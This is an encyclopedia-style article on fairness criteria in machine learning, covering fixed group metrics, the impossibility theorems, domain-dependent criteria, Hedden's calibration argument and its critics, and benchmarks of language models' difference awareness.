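# Context-dependent and dynamic fairness criteria in machine learning

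## What do fixed fairness metrics measure?

Fairness in machine learning is the study of how automated predictions treat different groups of people and how to correct unjust treatment. Banks, courts, employers and hospitals use these predictions to decide who gets a loan, who waits for trial in jail, who gets an interview and who gets extra care. The usual check is a fixed fairness metric, a statistical test that an analyst applies to one decision rule on one snapshot of data. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, call such tests "instantaneous" for that reason.

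Some researchers argue that no single fixed test works everywhere, and they propose two kinds of criteria to address the shortcomings of fixed metrics. Context-dependent criteria vary with the domain of the decision, while dynamic criteria judge how a population changes over time under a decision rule.

The shortcomings have a long history. In the 1960s and 1970s, as Smola and Smola recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), people who studied school exams and hiring tests came up with competing definitions of a fair test, and found that one test could not meet all of them together. Machine learning researchers later adopted these definitions and continued the debate over them.

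### From features to a decision

Suppose a bank must accept or refuse loan applications. It has facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history, which researchers call features. It also has records of past borrowers' features and whether they repaid. A learning algorithm uses those records to fit a formula that turns features into a score, here an estimated probability of repayment. The bank then picks a threshold and lends to everyone who scores above it.

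*Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, gives the standard result that the rule with the lowest expected cost is a threshold on the probability of the outcome, and that this threshold depends on the relative cost of the two possible errors. Suppose the bank earns $18 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $82 on a default. It breaks even on an applicant with an 82% chance of repaying, since 0.82 × 18 = 0.18 × 82, so it lends to applicants above 82% and refuses those below.

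A false positive is a loan to someone who defaults, and a false negative is a refusal to someone who would have repaid. Most fairness metrics compare a handful of rates between groups:

- The base rate is the share of a group that repays.
- The selection rate is the share of a group that gets a loan.
- The true positive rate is the share of repayers who get a loan.
- The false positive rate is the share of defaulters who get one.
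- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of approved applicants who repay.

True and false positive rates have different denominators from precision. The true positive rate is the bank's approval rate among people who would repay a loan, and the false positive rate is its approval rate among people who would default. Precision is the share of approved applicants who repay. Much of the dispute over fairness metrics is about which of these denominators matters.

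### Six definitions

In the formulas below, X stands for an applicant's features, G for the group (a or b), R for the score, D for the decision (1 means a loan) and Y for the outcome (1 means repayment). P( · | · ) is the probability of one thing given another.

Fairness through unawareness bars the decision rule from using group membership:

f(X, G) = f(X)

Leaving race or sex out of a model reflects the moral idea that neither should count in the decision. In practice this rule achieves little, because other features carry the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these features redundant encodings. Many features that are each barely related to group membership can together predict it accurately. The rule can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories,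 so a risk score that omits sex overstates women's risk (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*).

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

Demographic parity rests on an ideal of equal representation: each group should receive its proportional share of a good. US employment law uses a looser version, the four-fifths rule. As *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes it, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, note that an analyst can check demographic parity without knowing who would have repaid, which they say is why many legal and professional frameworks use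 it. This is also a weakness, because a bank could pass the test while picking creditworthy applicants from one group and filling the other group's quota with people who will default.

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and his co-authors proposed as a remedy, looks only at people who would succeed and requires equal true positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

Its moral claim is that people who would repay deserve the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Equalized odds adds the same condition for people who would default, so that false positive rates match too:

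P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

Both tests reflect the idea that, once a person's true outcome is taken into account, group membership should make no further difference to the prediction. A perfect predictor passes both, but fails demographic parity whenever base rates differ between groups.

Calibration within groups concerns the score rather than the decision:

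P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = b) = r

Calibration requires that if a bank gives a set of applicants a 70% chance of repaying, 70% of them should repay in each group. The moral idea is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, so there is no reason to treat people with equal scores differently. Calibration is a weak guarantee on its own, as Corbett-Davies and Goel show with the example of redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood. A bank that scores applicants on neighbourhood alone, ignoring their incomes and credit histories, can produce calibrated scores as long as both groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood. It can then refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas.

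Individual fairness drops groups altogether. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that for any two people x and y

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where M(x) gives the probabilities of each decision for person x, the function D (no relation to the decision above) measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are, and d measures how different two people are for the task at hand. Applied to loans, with the simplest choice of D, a distance of 0.1 between two applicants means that their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. The principle is Aristotle's, to treat like cases alike. All the difficulty sits in d. Someone has to decide which people are alike for lending, and Dwork and colleagues imagine that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation propose it. They concede that finding a justified measure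 is among the most challenging parts of their approach.

The group definitions lead to quite different lending decisions when applied to real credit scores. Hardt and his co-authors used 301,536 US scores from 2003 to calculate the most profitable thresholds under each rule, for a lender that breaks even when a borrower has an 82% chance of not defaulting. One threshold for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Black applicants who would not have defaulted qualified much less often than white or Asian ones under the single threshold, and demographic parity reversed this imbalance. The lender is hypothetical, and the figures count a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than default on a particular new loan. The researchers chose that outcome because it makes the differences between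 the rules easier to see.

### Procedures and outcomes

Some of these definitions restrict how a bank decides, and others restrict the overall results of its decisions. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (Schwöbel and Remmers, 2022) sorts the common metrics by this distinction and connects it to the philosopher John Rawls's ideas of pure and perfect procedural justice. Under pure procedural justice, no independent standard exists for the right result, and whatever a fair process yields is fair, as in a fair lottery. Under perfect procedural justice, people know beforehand what a just result looks like and choose a procedure that delivers it.

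Unawareness and the causal criteria apply to procedures. The causal criteria forbid group membership from influencing a decision through paths that people judge illegitimate. Schwöbel and Remmers classify demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and individual fairness as outcome criteria, though individual fairness is a borderline case because it constrains how the decision rule treats each pair of people. Their scheme does not include calibration, which is closer to an outcome criterion because checking it requires data on who repaid.

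US law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment, the use of a protected trait in a decision, from disparate impact, an unjustified effect on a protected group regardless of intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss, the Supreme Court ruled that an employer's high school diploma requirement for promotion was illegal. The requirement never mentioned race, but it excluded most Black employees from consideration and had little to do with job performance.

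A procedure can also be objectionable even if its outcome figures look fine. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, notes that two models with identical distributions of predictions may use entirely different grounds for different groups, which no audit of outcomes will reveal. Hardt and his co-authors proved a stronger result, which also limits their own proposal, using two imaginary worlds. In one, the most accurate score combines an applicant's financial record with the applicant's group, which looks like profiling. In the other, repayment depends only on wealth, which happens to differ between groups, and the most accurate score is wealth itself. They chose the numbers so that groups, outcomes and scores have exactly the same joint distribution in both worlds. Any test that uses only those quantities must therefore give the same result for the profiling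 score and the wealth score.

### Why the metrics conflict

The group metrics also conflict with each other. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans, and 50 people in group a would repay, compared with 20 in group b, the disadvantaged group. The bank achieves a true positive rate of 80% and a precision of 80% in both groups.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay (base rate) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
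| Approved, repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, default | 10 | 4 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 10 | 4 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 40 | 76 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

Equal opportunity holds, and approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups. But equalized odds fails, because applicants who would default are four times as likely to get a loan in group a as in group b. Demographic parity also fails. Group b's selection rate is only 40% of group a's, which is below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule.

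No cleverer model within these constraints would help. Write p for the base rate, PPV for precision, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. The approved repayers make up a share p × TPR of the group. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV approved defaulters. Dividing the approved defaulters by all defaulters, a share 1 − p of the group, gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

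Chouldechova (2017) derived this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. It gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group a and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group b. When precision and the true positive rate are fixed, the base rate determines the false positive rate. The bank could raise group b's false positive rate to 20% while still approving 80% of repayers, but it would then lend to 16 defaulters and 16 repayers, and precision for that group would drop to 50%. Or it could cut group a's false positive rate to 5% while keeping precision at 80%, but it would then approve only 20% of that group's repayers.

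Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the parallel result for scores. Their three conditions were calibration within groups, the same average score for repayers in both groups, and the same average score for defaulters in both groups. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate p, so if repayers score m₁ on average and defaulters m₀, then p = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. Rearranged, m₀ = (1 − m₁) × p/(1 − p). When p differs between the groups, the same m₁ and m₀ can satisfy this equation in both only if m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, which means prediction is perfect. They also showed that the conditions can nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

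Demographic parity and equalized odds also conflict. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). The selection rates are therefore equal only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. Bargh and colleagues give a hypothetical mortgage example of the second case. Base rates are 33% among older workers and 10% among younger ones, and the bank shortlists 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in each group. This satisfies both criteria, but the bank selects repayers no better than it would at random.

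The theorems grew out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, answered that the score's predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Each was right about the metric it used. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants and found reoffending rates of 51% for Black and 39% for white defendants. Here the "positive" outcome is reoffending, and a false positive harms the defendant. If precision and true positive rates were equal for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

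Whether this difference in error rates is unjust remains open. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that unequal error rates are to be expected when groups have different distributions of risk and a score captures that risk accurately, and that forcing the rates to match usually means misclassifying some people on purpose. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, goes further and argues that equal false positive rates do not track fairness at all. Hardt et al. reply that when a score predicts badly for a group, the burden falls on that group's creditworthy members, and that equalising error rates shifts it to the bank, which can collect better data. The identity above supports the sceptics in that a gap in false positive rates is not by itself evidence that the bank applied a different standard, but it does not show that the people disadvantaged by the gap have no complaint.

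Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, showed that a calibrated score can also satisfy one error condition, such as equal false negative rates, but that no method for doing this is better than randomising a share of an existing classifier's predictions. Smola and Smola proved that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness. Each criterion compares one average between the groups, and a finite set of averages cannot determine a whole distribution, so as long as the groups' data differ at all, some further criterion fails, even when base rates are equal.

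### What the tests leave out

Every group metric above is calculated from a single table of groups, scores, decisions and outcomes. The table omits the domain, although Smola and Smola suggest that the choice of criterion should depend on it. For example, a court might care most about matching error rates, and an employer about matching selection rates. The table also omits the history behind the base rates, so a 20% repayment rate enters the formulas in the same way whether it reflects low wages, past exclusion from credit or a biased record of who defaulted. Finally, it omits the later consequences of decisions. *Classification* formally assumes that nothing the decision maker does can influence the outcome, but adds that real decisions often violate this assumption, as when a prediction that a student will drop out leads a school to offer help. A loan can start a business or ruin a credit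 record, and either result changes who looks creditworthy the next time the bank runs its test. For this reason, Schwöbel and Remmers want designers to model a rule's later effects alongside its metric.

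## Why might the right criterion differ between domains?

Societies distribute different goods for different reasons. The political philosopher Michael Walzer used this observation in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) to argue that no single principle can govern everything a society distributes. Medical care should go to the sick, offices to the qualified and punishment to those who deserve it, while ordinary commodities can go to whoever will pay for them. For Walzer, injustice often comes from letting success in one sphere bring advantages in another, as when the rich buy political office. Similarly, an employer who screens applicants by credit score lets their standing with lenders affect whether they get a job.

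If Walzer is right, a fairness metric that suits loans may be the wrong one for hospital care. Reuben Binns makes a related argument in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020), that fairness measures often clash because of unstated assumptions about where the unfairness lies in a particular setting. Suppose one admissions officer wants to admit students on exam marks alone, and another wants to adjust the marks for the quality of each applicant's school. Both want to treat like cases alike, but they disagree about whether equal marks make two applicants alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* finds the same ambiguity in the dispute over COMPAS, where "treat like cases alike" could mean that people who are equally likely to reoffend should get the same score, or that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend.

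The impossibility theorems still hold on this view, but they matter less. If only one of two conflicting metrics captures something that people in a given domain are owed, giving up the other does not make decisions in that domain less fair.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari turned this line of thought into a general principle called fair equality of chances. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, state it as follows:

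F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

Here b is the benefit or harm a person gets from the system, and F is its distribution. The letters s and s′ stand for morally arbitrary factors, such as race, that should make no difference, and d stands for the morally decisive factors that can justify unequal results. People with the same d must therefore have the same prospects, whatever their s. In older economic models of equality of opportunity, only effort can justify inequality, whereas d can also be need, merit or a right.

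Several familiar metrics follow from different choices of b and d. In lending, b can be getting a loan. If every applicant has an equal claim to one, d is the same for everyone and the formula becomes demographic parity. If the claim depends on whether the applicant would repay, the formula becomes equalized odds, or equal opportunity if only applicants who would repay are considered. In insurance, b can be a payout and d the premium a customer pays. The formula then requires customers who pay the same premium to have the same chance of a payout in every group, which amounts to calibration. The formula does not determine which choice of b and d is right, so the argument for a choice has to come from the domain.

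### Features that change the answer

The right criterion depends heavily on whether a decision helps people or punishes them. If a county used COMPAS scores to offer job training and drug treatment instead of to jail people before trial, the scores and their error rates would stay the same. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the higher false positive rate for Black defendants, which looks unfair when a high score means jail, does not look unfair to them when it brings useful services. White defendants might complain instead, because those who went on to reoffend were more likely than their Black counterparts to have received low scores, and would now miss out on help.

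Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to score job seekers on their employment prospects. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reports that it gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes. An employer might reasonably prefer candidates who are likely to do well. But an agency meant to help people find work needs a different reason to turn someone away, such as evidence that its help would do that person little good.

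It also matters who bears each error. A bank pays for most of its own bad loans, but a court pays for neither of its mistakes. A defendant whom the court needlessly detains loses freedom and perhaps a job, and the victims of a defendant whom it wrongly releases bear the other cost. Suppose p is the chance that a defendant will reoffend, C₁ the cost of detaining someone who would not have, and C₂ the cost of releasing someone who would. Detention has the lower expected cost when p × C₂ > (1 − p) × C₁, which means

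p > C₁/(C₁ + C₂)

If wrongful detention and wrongful release do equal harm, the threshold for detention is 50%. If wrongful detention does twice as much harm, because the defendant has no savings and will lose a home, the threshold rises to 67%. Long rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness but accepts this kind of adjustment. Long holds that a fair decision maker gives the harms of error equal weight for each group, which can require different thresholds where those harms differ. Two defendants with the same risk may then get different decisions, which a single threshold for everyone would not allow.

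Baumann argues that appropriate fairness metrics depend on a domain's ethics and potential harms, and treats insurance as a case that needs tailored criteria. There is a good argument for calibration in insurance pricing. A premium is a price rather than a yes-or-no decision, so error rates have no obvious meaning. An insured driver who never crashes was still protected against a real risk. Suppose two equally large groups of drivers have a 5% and a 10% chance of a $10,000 claim. Calibrated premiums that just cover the claims average $500 and $1,000. If the insurer charged both groups $750, the safer drivers would pay an average of $250 more than their expected claims, subsidizing the riskier group.

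Whether that transfer is unfair depends on what the insurance covers. Many countries charge healthy and sick people the same for health insurance, on the principle that nobody should pay more for being ill. So calibrated premiums make sense only where customers ought to pay for their own risk, which is easier to defend for driving than for illness.

Calibration also depends on the label measuring the right thing. Baumann summarises a well-known medical case from Obermeyer and co-authors (2019), in which a widely used algorithm meant to find patients with high health needs used healthcare costs as a proxy for need. The algorithm favoured white patients, so fewer Black patients received the support they needed.

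A calibration test can miss unequal access to care. Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of spending a year for patients in group a, but only $1,500 in the disadvantaged group, b, whose members get less treatment. A score that predicts costs perfectly is calibrated for cost in both groups. But a patient with a predicted cost of $6,000 has three illnesses in group a and four in group b. If a hospital offers extra care to everyone whose predicted cost is above $6,000, patients in group b must be sicker to qualify.

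Equal opportunity would fail in the same way if the hospital used cost as its label, since it relies on that label too. Demographic parity would avoid this problem because it ignores the label, but it would also ignore any real difference in need between the groups. It would be better to predict illness instead of spending. Replacing the label is harder for courts. COMPAS's developers wanted to predict reoffending, but their data recorded arrests, and courts have no complete record of crimes to use instead.

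An employer with a fixed number of posts can hire more people from one group only by hiring fewer from the other, whereas a bank can lend to more people in one group without refusing anyone in the other. Suppose 200 people apply for 14 posts, 100 from each group, and 50 applicants in group a and 20 in group b are qualified. Even an employer who can identify all the qualified applicants must turn away 56 of them. Equal opportunity and demographic parity would both fill every post with a qualified person, but they would divide the posts differently. Equal opportunity would give 10 posts to group a and 4 to group b, so that each qualified applicant has a 20% chance. Demographic parity would give 7 posts to each group, so a qualified applicant would have a 14% chance in group a and a 35% chance in group b.

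This removes a common objection to demographic parity, that it forces a decision maker to choose people who will fail. The remaining objection is that qualified applicants in group a have worse odds than those in group b. That is a real grievance if jobs are rewards for individual merit, but an employer may have grounds to accept it if jobs are also a way for a group to become established in a profession. Another reason not to rely on equal opportunity alone is that an employer's label is often a manager's rating, which can reflect the manager's prejudices.

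### Hedden's case for a single requirement

All of this suggests that no statistical test is both general and important. The philosopher Brian Hedden has offered the best-known argument for an exception. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) examines which of eleven statistical criteria could be necessary for fairness everywhere. A criterion is ruled out if even one perfectly fair algorithm violates it.

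In Hedden's example, each person randomly receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm reports the number on each person's label as their score and predicts heads if that number is above 0.5. The algorithm ignores the rooms and uses exactly the right evidence, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict better. It is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone because of their room.

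Now suppose that the coins happen to fall as follows, and that they land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Land heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads (selection rate) | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| True positive rate | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
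| Precision | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The algorithm satisfies only one of the eleven criteria, calibration within groups. It violates the rest, including demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and equal precision. The base rates are equal, so the usual explanation for conflicts between metrics does not apply. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50/50 and therefore harder to predict.

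Hedden's example does not rule out calibration, because a label of 0.75 means a 75% chance of heads in either room. Hedden gives the usual reason in favor of calibration, that a score should mean the same thing in every group, since otherwise it seems to treat people differently because of their group. But Hedden says only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary, and that it is probably not sufficient.

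Hedden also makes this argument without coins, by imagining a calibrated algorithm that predicts loan defaults or reoffending from people's features, some of which they may have because of past injustice. If those people are randomly assigned to two rooms, the error rates can again differ between the rooms, even though nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room.

Hedden's argument has two limits that matter for choosing criteria by domain. It concerns predictions, while most of the features discussed above concern decisions. A court could use a calibrated score and still set different thresholds for different groups, which Hedden lists as a possible response to injustice, along with reparations and changes to the tax code. Hedden also accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, even though they do not constitute it.

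The hospital case fits this view better than one might expect. The algorithm predicted costs, and Hedden could say that the prediction was fair but the hospital's use of it was not. This position is coherent, but it means that calibration explains little about what went wrong.

### Replies to Hedden

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) disputes the idea that calibrated scores mean the same thing for everyone, because real people belong to many groups at once. In Hu's example, everyone has a risk score of 8, which should mean an 80% chance of the outcome. The actual rate is 80% among Black people, white people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, but 92.5% among men and 67.5% among women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman, a group in which 70% have the outcome. Her score could therefore mean an 80%, 67.5% or 70% chance, depending on which group one uses.

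Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every possible group, because for any imperfect predictor one can define a group containing only the people it got wrong. Computer scientists have developed methods that calibrate scores in many overlapping groups at once, but Hu argues that these help only to the extent that they include the right group for each person. An analyst who already knew the right group for everyone could look up each person's risk directly and would not need a guarantee of calibration.

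Hu's argument weakens Hedden's positive case for calibration, but it does not support the other metrics, since according to Hu the same problem affects any attempt to draw conclusions about fairness to individuals from group statistics. The argument does show that someone has to choose which groups to check. The example of the coins and rooms hides that choice because each person in it belongs to only one group.

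In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object to using coins as a model for predictions about people. One can learn a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but a court can't release the same defendant many times, so its algorithm relies on what similar defendants did. Viganò and her co-authors compare two car insurers. One bases a customer's premium on that customer's own driving record. The other bases it on the accidents of people of the same age and sex, which makes the customer pay for other people's driving. They argue that this is wrong unless something justifies it, because people have a claim to be treated as individuals, and that keeping errors proportionate across groups could be part of the justification.

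The philosopher Frederick Schauer has rejected this kind of distinction, arguing that even evidence about one individual relies on generalisations. Viganò and colleagues answer that generalising from a person's own past is different from generalising from other people's. They also accept that the claim to individual treatment can be outweighed. For example, an emergency doctor should use statistics about a patient's race if that makes the patient more likely to survive.

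Hedden's version with loan defaults and random rooms partly answers them, because an algorithm of that kind would normally learn from other people's data. Their positive claim is only that equalized odds or some similar metric might be necessary when predictions rely on data about others, and they do not claim to know which.

Other critics say that the example of the rooms omits what matters most, a history of disadvantage such as poverty lasting generations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for others. The reasons for this requirement depend on actual history, so it need not hold in every imaginable case. Grant adds that poor people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, such as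 an address in a wealthy area, so someone from a poor neighbourhood who would repay a loan may have no way to show it.

Hedden accepts that rooms have no history of oppression, but answers that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. That is correct for criteria that are supposed to hold everywhere, but the argument is much weaker against a requirement that applies only to certain groups in certain domains, such as a duty on courts to keep false positive rates similar across races. Someone who proposes such a requirement still has to explain why it applies in that domain, and unequal error rates alone are not enough to justify it.

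The philosopher Benjamin Eva has proposed as another general requirement that differences in groups' average risk scores should match the differences in their base rates. Eva thinks it would be unfair to treat two groups as equally risky if one was riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of airport security. Passengers are not equally likely to carry a weapon, but everyone puts their bags through the scanner, and many people think this is what makes the process fair.

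### One model, many domains

A credit model is used for one task, so its designers can at least argue about which fairness metric suits lending. A language model may answer a question about asylum law and then help write a job advertisement, so a single rule for handling group differences is likely to be wrong for some of its uses.

Truong and colleagues want evaluators of generative systems to use fair equality of chances to define unfairness before they measure it. An evaluator would first say what benefit or harm the output causes, which factors are arbitrary, and which can justify a difference. They think developers often skip this step and go straight from a vague concern to a benchmark. They cite toxicity measures that ignored dialect and cultural context and flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content. Their proposal makes the assumptions behind a metric explicit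 but leaves the moral choices to the evaluator.

Most fairness tests for language models have required identical treatment by default. They change the group named in a question and count any change in the answer as bias. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 benchmarks and found that 32 used this standard. A model that treats groups identically can give false answers. For example, the US military draft has applied to men but not to women, and a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jews.

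One set of eight benchmarks, each with 2,000 questions, tests whether models can identify when groups should be treated differently. Four are descriptive, with factual answers on subjects such as US discrimination law and religious persecution. The other four are normative, with answers that depend on values. One of these has questions about whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans, white Americans or neither into a given occupation, and it counts "Black Americans" as correct where they are underrepresented. In each benchmark, half the questions call for distinguishing between groups and half call for equal treatment.

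The researchers scored models on two measures. Difference awareness is the share of the 1,000 questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness is

A/(A + W)

where A is the number of those correct answers and W is the number of times the model wrongly distinguishes between groups when it should treat them equally. Random guessing scores about a third on both. A model that always answers "treat them the same" gets zero for difference awareness. One that picks the right group whenever a distinction is due, but also draws a distinction in every other case, gets 100% for difference awareness and 50% for contextual awareness.

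Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Prompts to avoid bias nearly always reduced difference awareness, even on factual questions. With such a prompt, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was.

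The normative scores measure agreement with particular values as well as sensitivity to context. Someone who opposes all affirmative action would score zero for difference awareness on the recruitment questions, however well they understood the labour market. Wang and her co-authors acknowledge that people can dispute these values, and they advise against averaging the eight benchmarks. They also note that half the benchmarks are specific to the United States and that multiple-choice answers may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use.

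Fair equality of chances is one way to frame the recruitment questions. If underrepresentation is the decisive factor, any underrepresented group should get the extra effort, whatever its race. The answer for a particular occupation differs between Black and white Americans because their representation differs, but the same rule applies to both. A critic can accept the formula and still deny that underrepresentation is a good enough reason for extra effort.

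*DART* (2026) describes a training method that raised a small model's accuracy on difference-awareness questions from 39.0% to 68.8%. Training for accuracy sometimes made the model's explanations more harmful, so the method adds a stage that finds and repairs harmful explanations. The tools used to measure harm were not designed for questions where a good answer has to mention demographic groups, so the safety results are less certain than the gain in accuracy.

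Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They retested the four normative benchmarks on ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. Their method prompts a model to decide whether group membership matters in the situation before answering the question. It produced higher difference awareness than any of four other prompting methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

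On the recruitment questions, GPT-5.6-Luna with an ordinary prompt correctly answered about 768 of the 1,000 questions that called for a distinction and about 440 of the 1,000 that called for equal treatment. The two-step method raised the first figure to 897 but lowered the second to 140, so overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. In the first step, the model classified group membership as relevant in 97% of cases, although it was relevant in only half.

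When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct answer to the first step, the model's overall accuracy on these questions rose to 86%. So the model could usually apply the right principle when told which one to use, and most of its errors came from failing to distinguish the situations. This made much less difference on two of the other benchmarks, which concern harmful assumptions and offensive phrases. The experiment limited each answer to a single token, roughly a word, so it did not test whether the models would do better if they could reason before answering.

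## What social conditions does a fairness rule take for granted?

A bank can choose the right fairness metric for lending, satisfy it, and still help perpetuate an injustice. For example, a lender with calibrated scores and a single threshold will still refuse more members of a group that has little wealth because banks refused their grandparents mortgages. The metric takes structural conditions as given, meaning the laws, institutions and inherited inequalities that shape people's chances before and after the decision.

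In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave an influential account of how such an arrangement can be unjust even if nobody intended it. In her account, structural injustice exists when institutions together put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while giving others power or abundant resources. Her main example is the clothing industry. The US retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which passed the order to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, which used many small factories. Firms low in the chain were often close to insolvency and under pressure to fill orders cheaply. Workers' wages often came to less than 6% of the retail price. Many factories broke labour laws, but Young argues that working conditions also resulted from firms and shoppers pursuing ordinary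 goals within accepted rules.

Underfunded schools, low wages and segregated housing may all have contributed to a low credit score, even if the loan officer who acts on it is not prejudiced.

### The trouble with accurate decisions

If a group really does have worse prospects, an accurate algorithm will predict worse outcomes for it, and it is not obvious what is wrong with that. The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson examines this question in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021). Some of the disparity in predictions comes from distorted data, such as arrest records that overstate Black people's offending. But Eidelson argues that in an unjust society, some of it must reflect real differences in people's circumstances, and better data would not remove that part.

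Eidelson first argues that inequality does extra harm when it follows a visible trait such as race. Employers who notice the pattern start using race as a proxy for skill, and people who expect to be turned away have less reason to train, which confirms the employers' belief. Segregation makes this worse because one person's setback may also cost neighbours and relatives a job contact. Stigma also affects how the public explains a group's poverty and makes people less sympathetic to the group.

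Second, accurate selection on merit reproduces these patterns. As Eidelson points out, a more random procedure would reproduce them less. The objection would therefore apply even to an omniscient employer who always picked the best candidates, if those candidates were disproportionately white men. Schwöbel and Remmers give an example from lending. A bank that approves only wealthy applicants will be very accurate, because such applicants can repay from other income if an investment fails. But people born into poorer families will never get the loan that might have made them wealthier.

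This is a reason to give up some accuracy, and how much depends on how much harm mistakes cause. For example, a loan that ends in default can leave the borrower worse off than a refusal would have.

Eidelson contrasts this argument with one from another legal scholar, Deborah Hellman, who thinks the wrong is done to individuals. On Hellman's view, a decision-maker compounds an injustice by treating its effects as a reason to make the victim still worse off. The two views can differ on particular applicants, such as a white man whose credit suffered after an unlawful dismissal. If the bank refuses him because of his credit, he has a complaint on Hellman's view, but the refusal does nothing to sustain a racial pattern. Eidelson's argument concerns the future effects of many decisions on society, so it more directly supports a criterion that tracks groups over time.

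### Who defines merit?

The economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe question the idea of merit in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020). They define "merit" as whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity or a borrower's repayment. They show that a decision-maker who predicts merit perfectly and maximises its own objective has equal precision across groups. For example, a bank that perfectly predicts repayment would approve only people who will repay, so its precision would be 100% in every group. A test of equal precision can therefore reveal prejudice, bad measurement or imperfect prediction, but it cannot show that the bank has the wrong objective.

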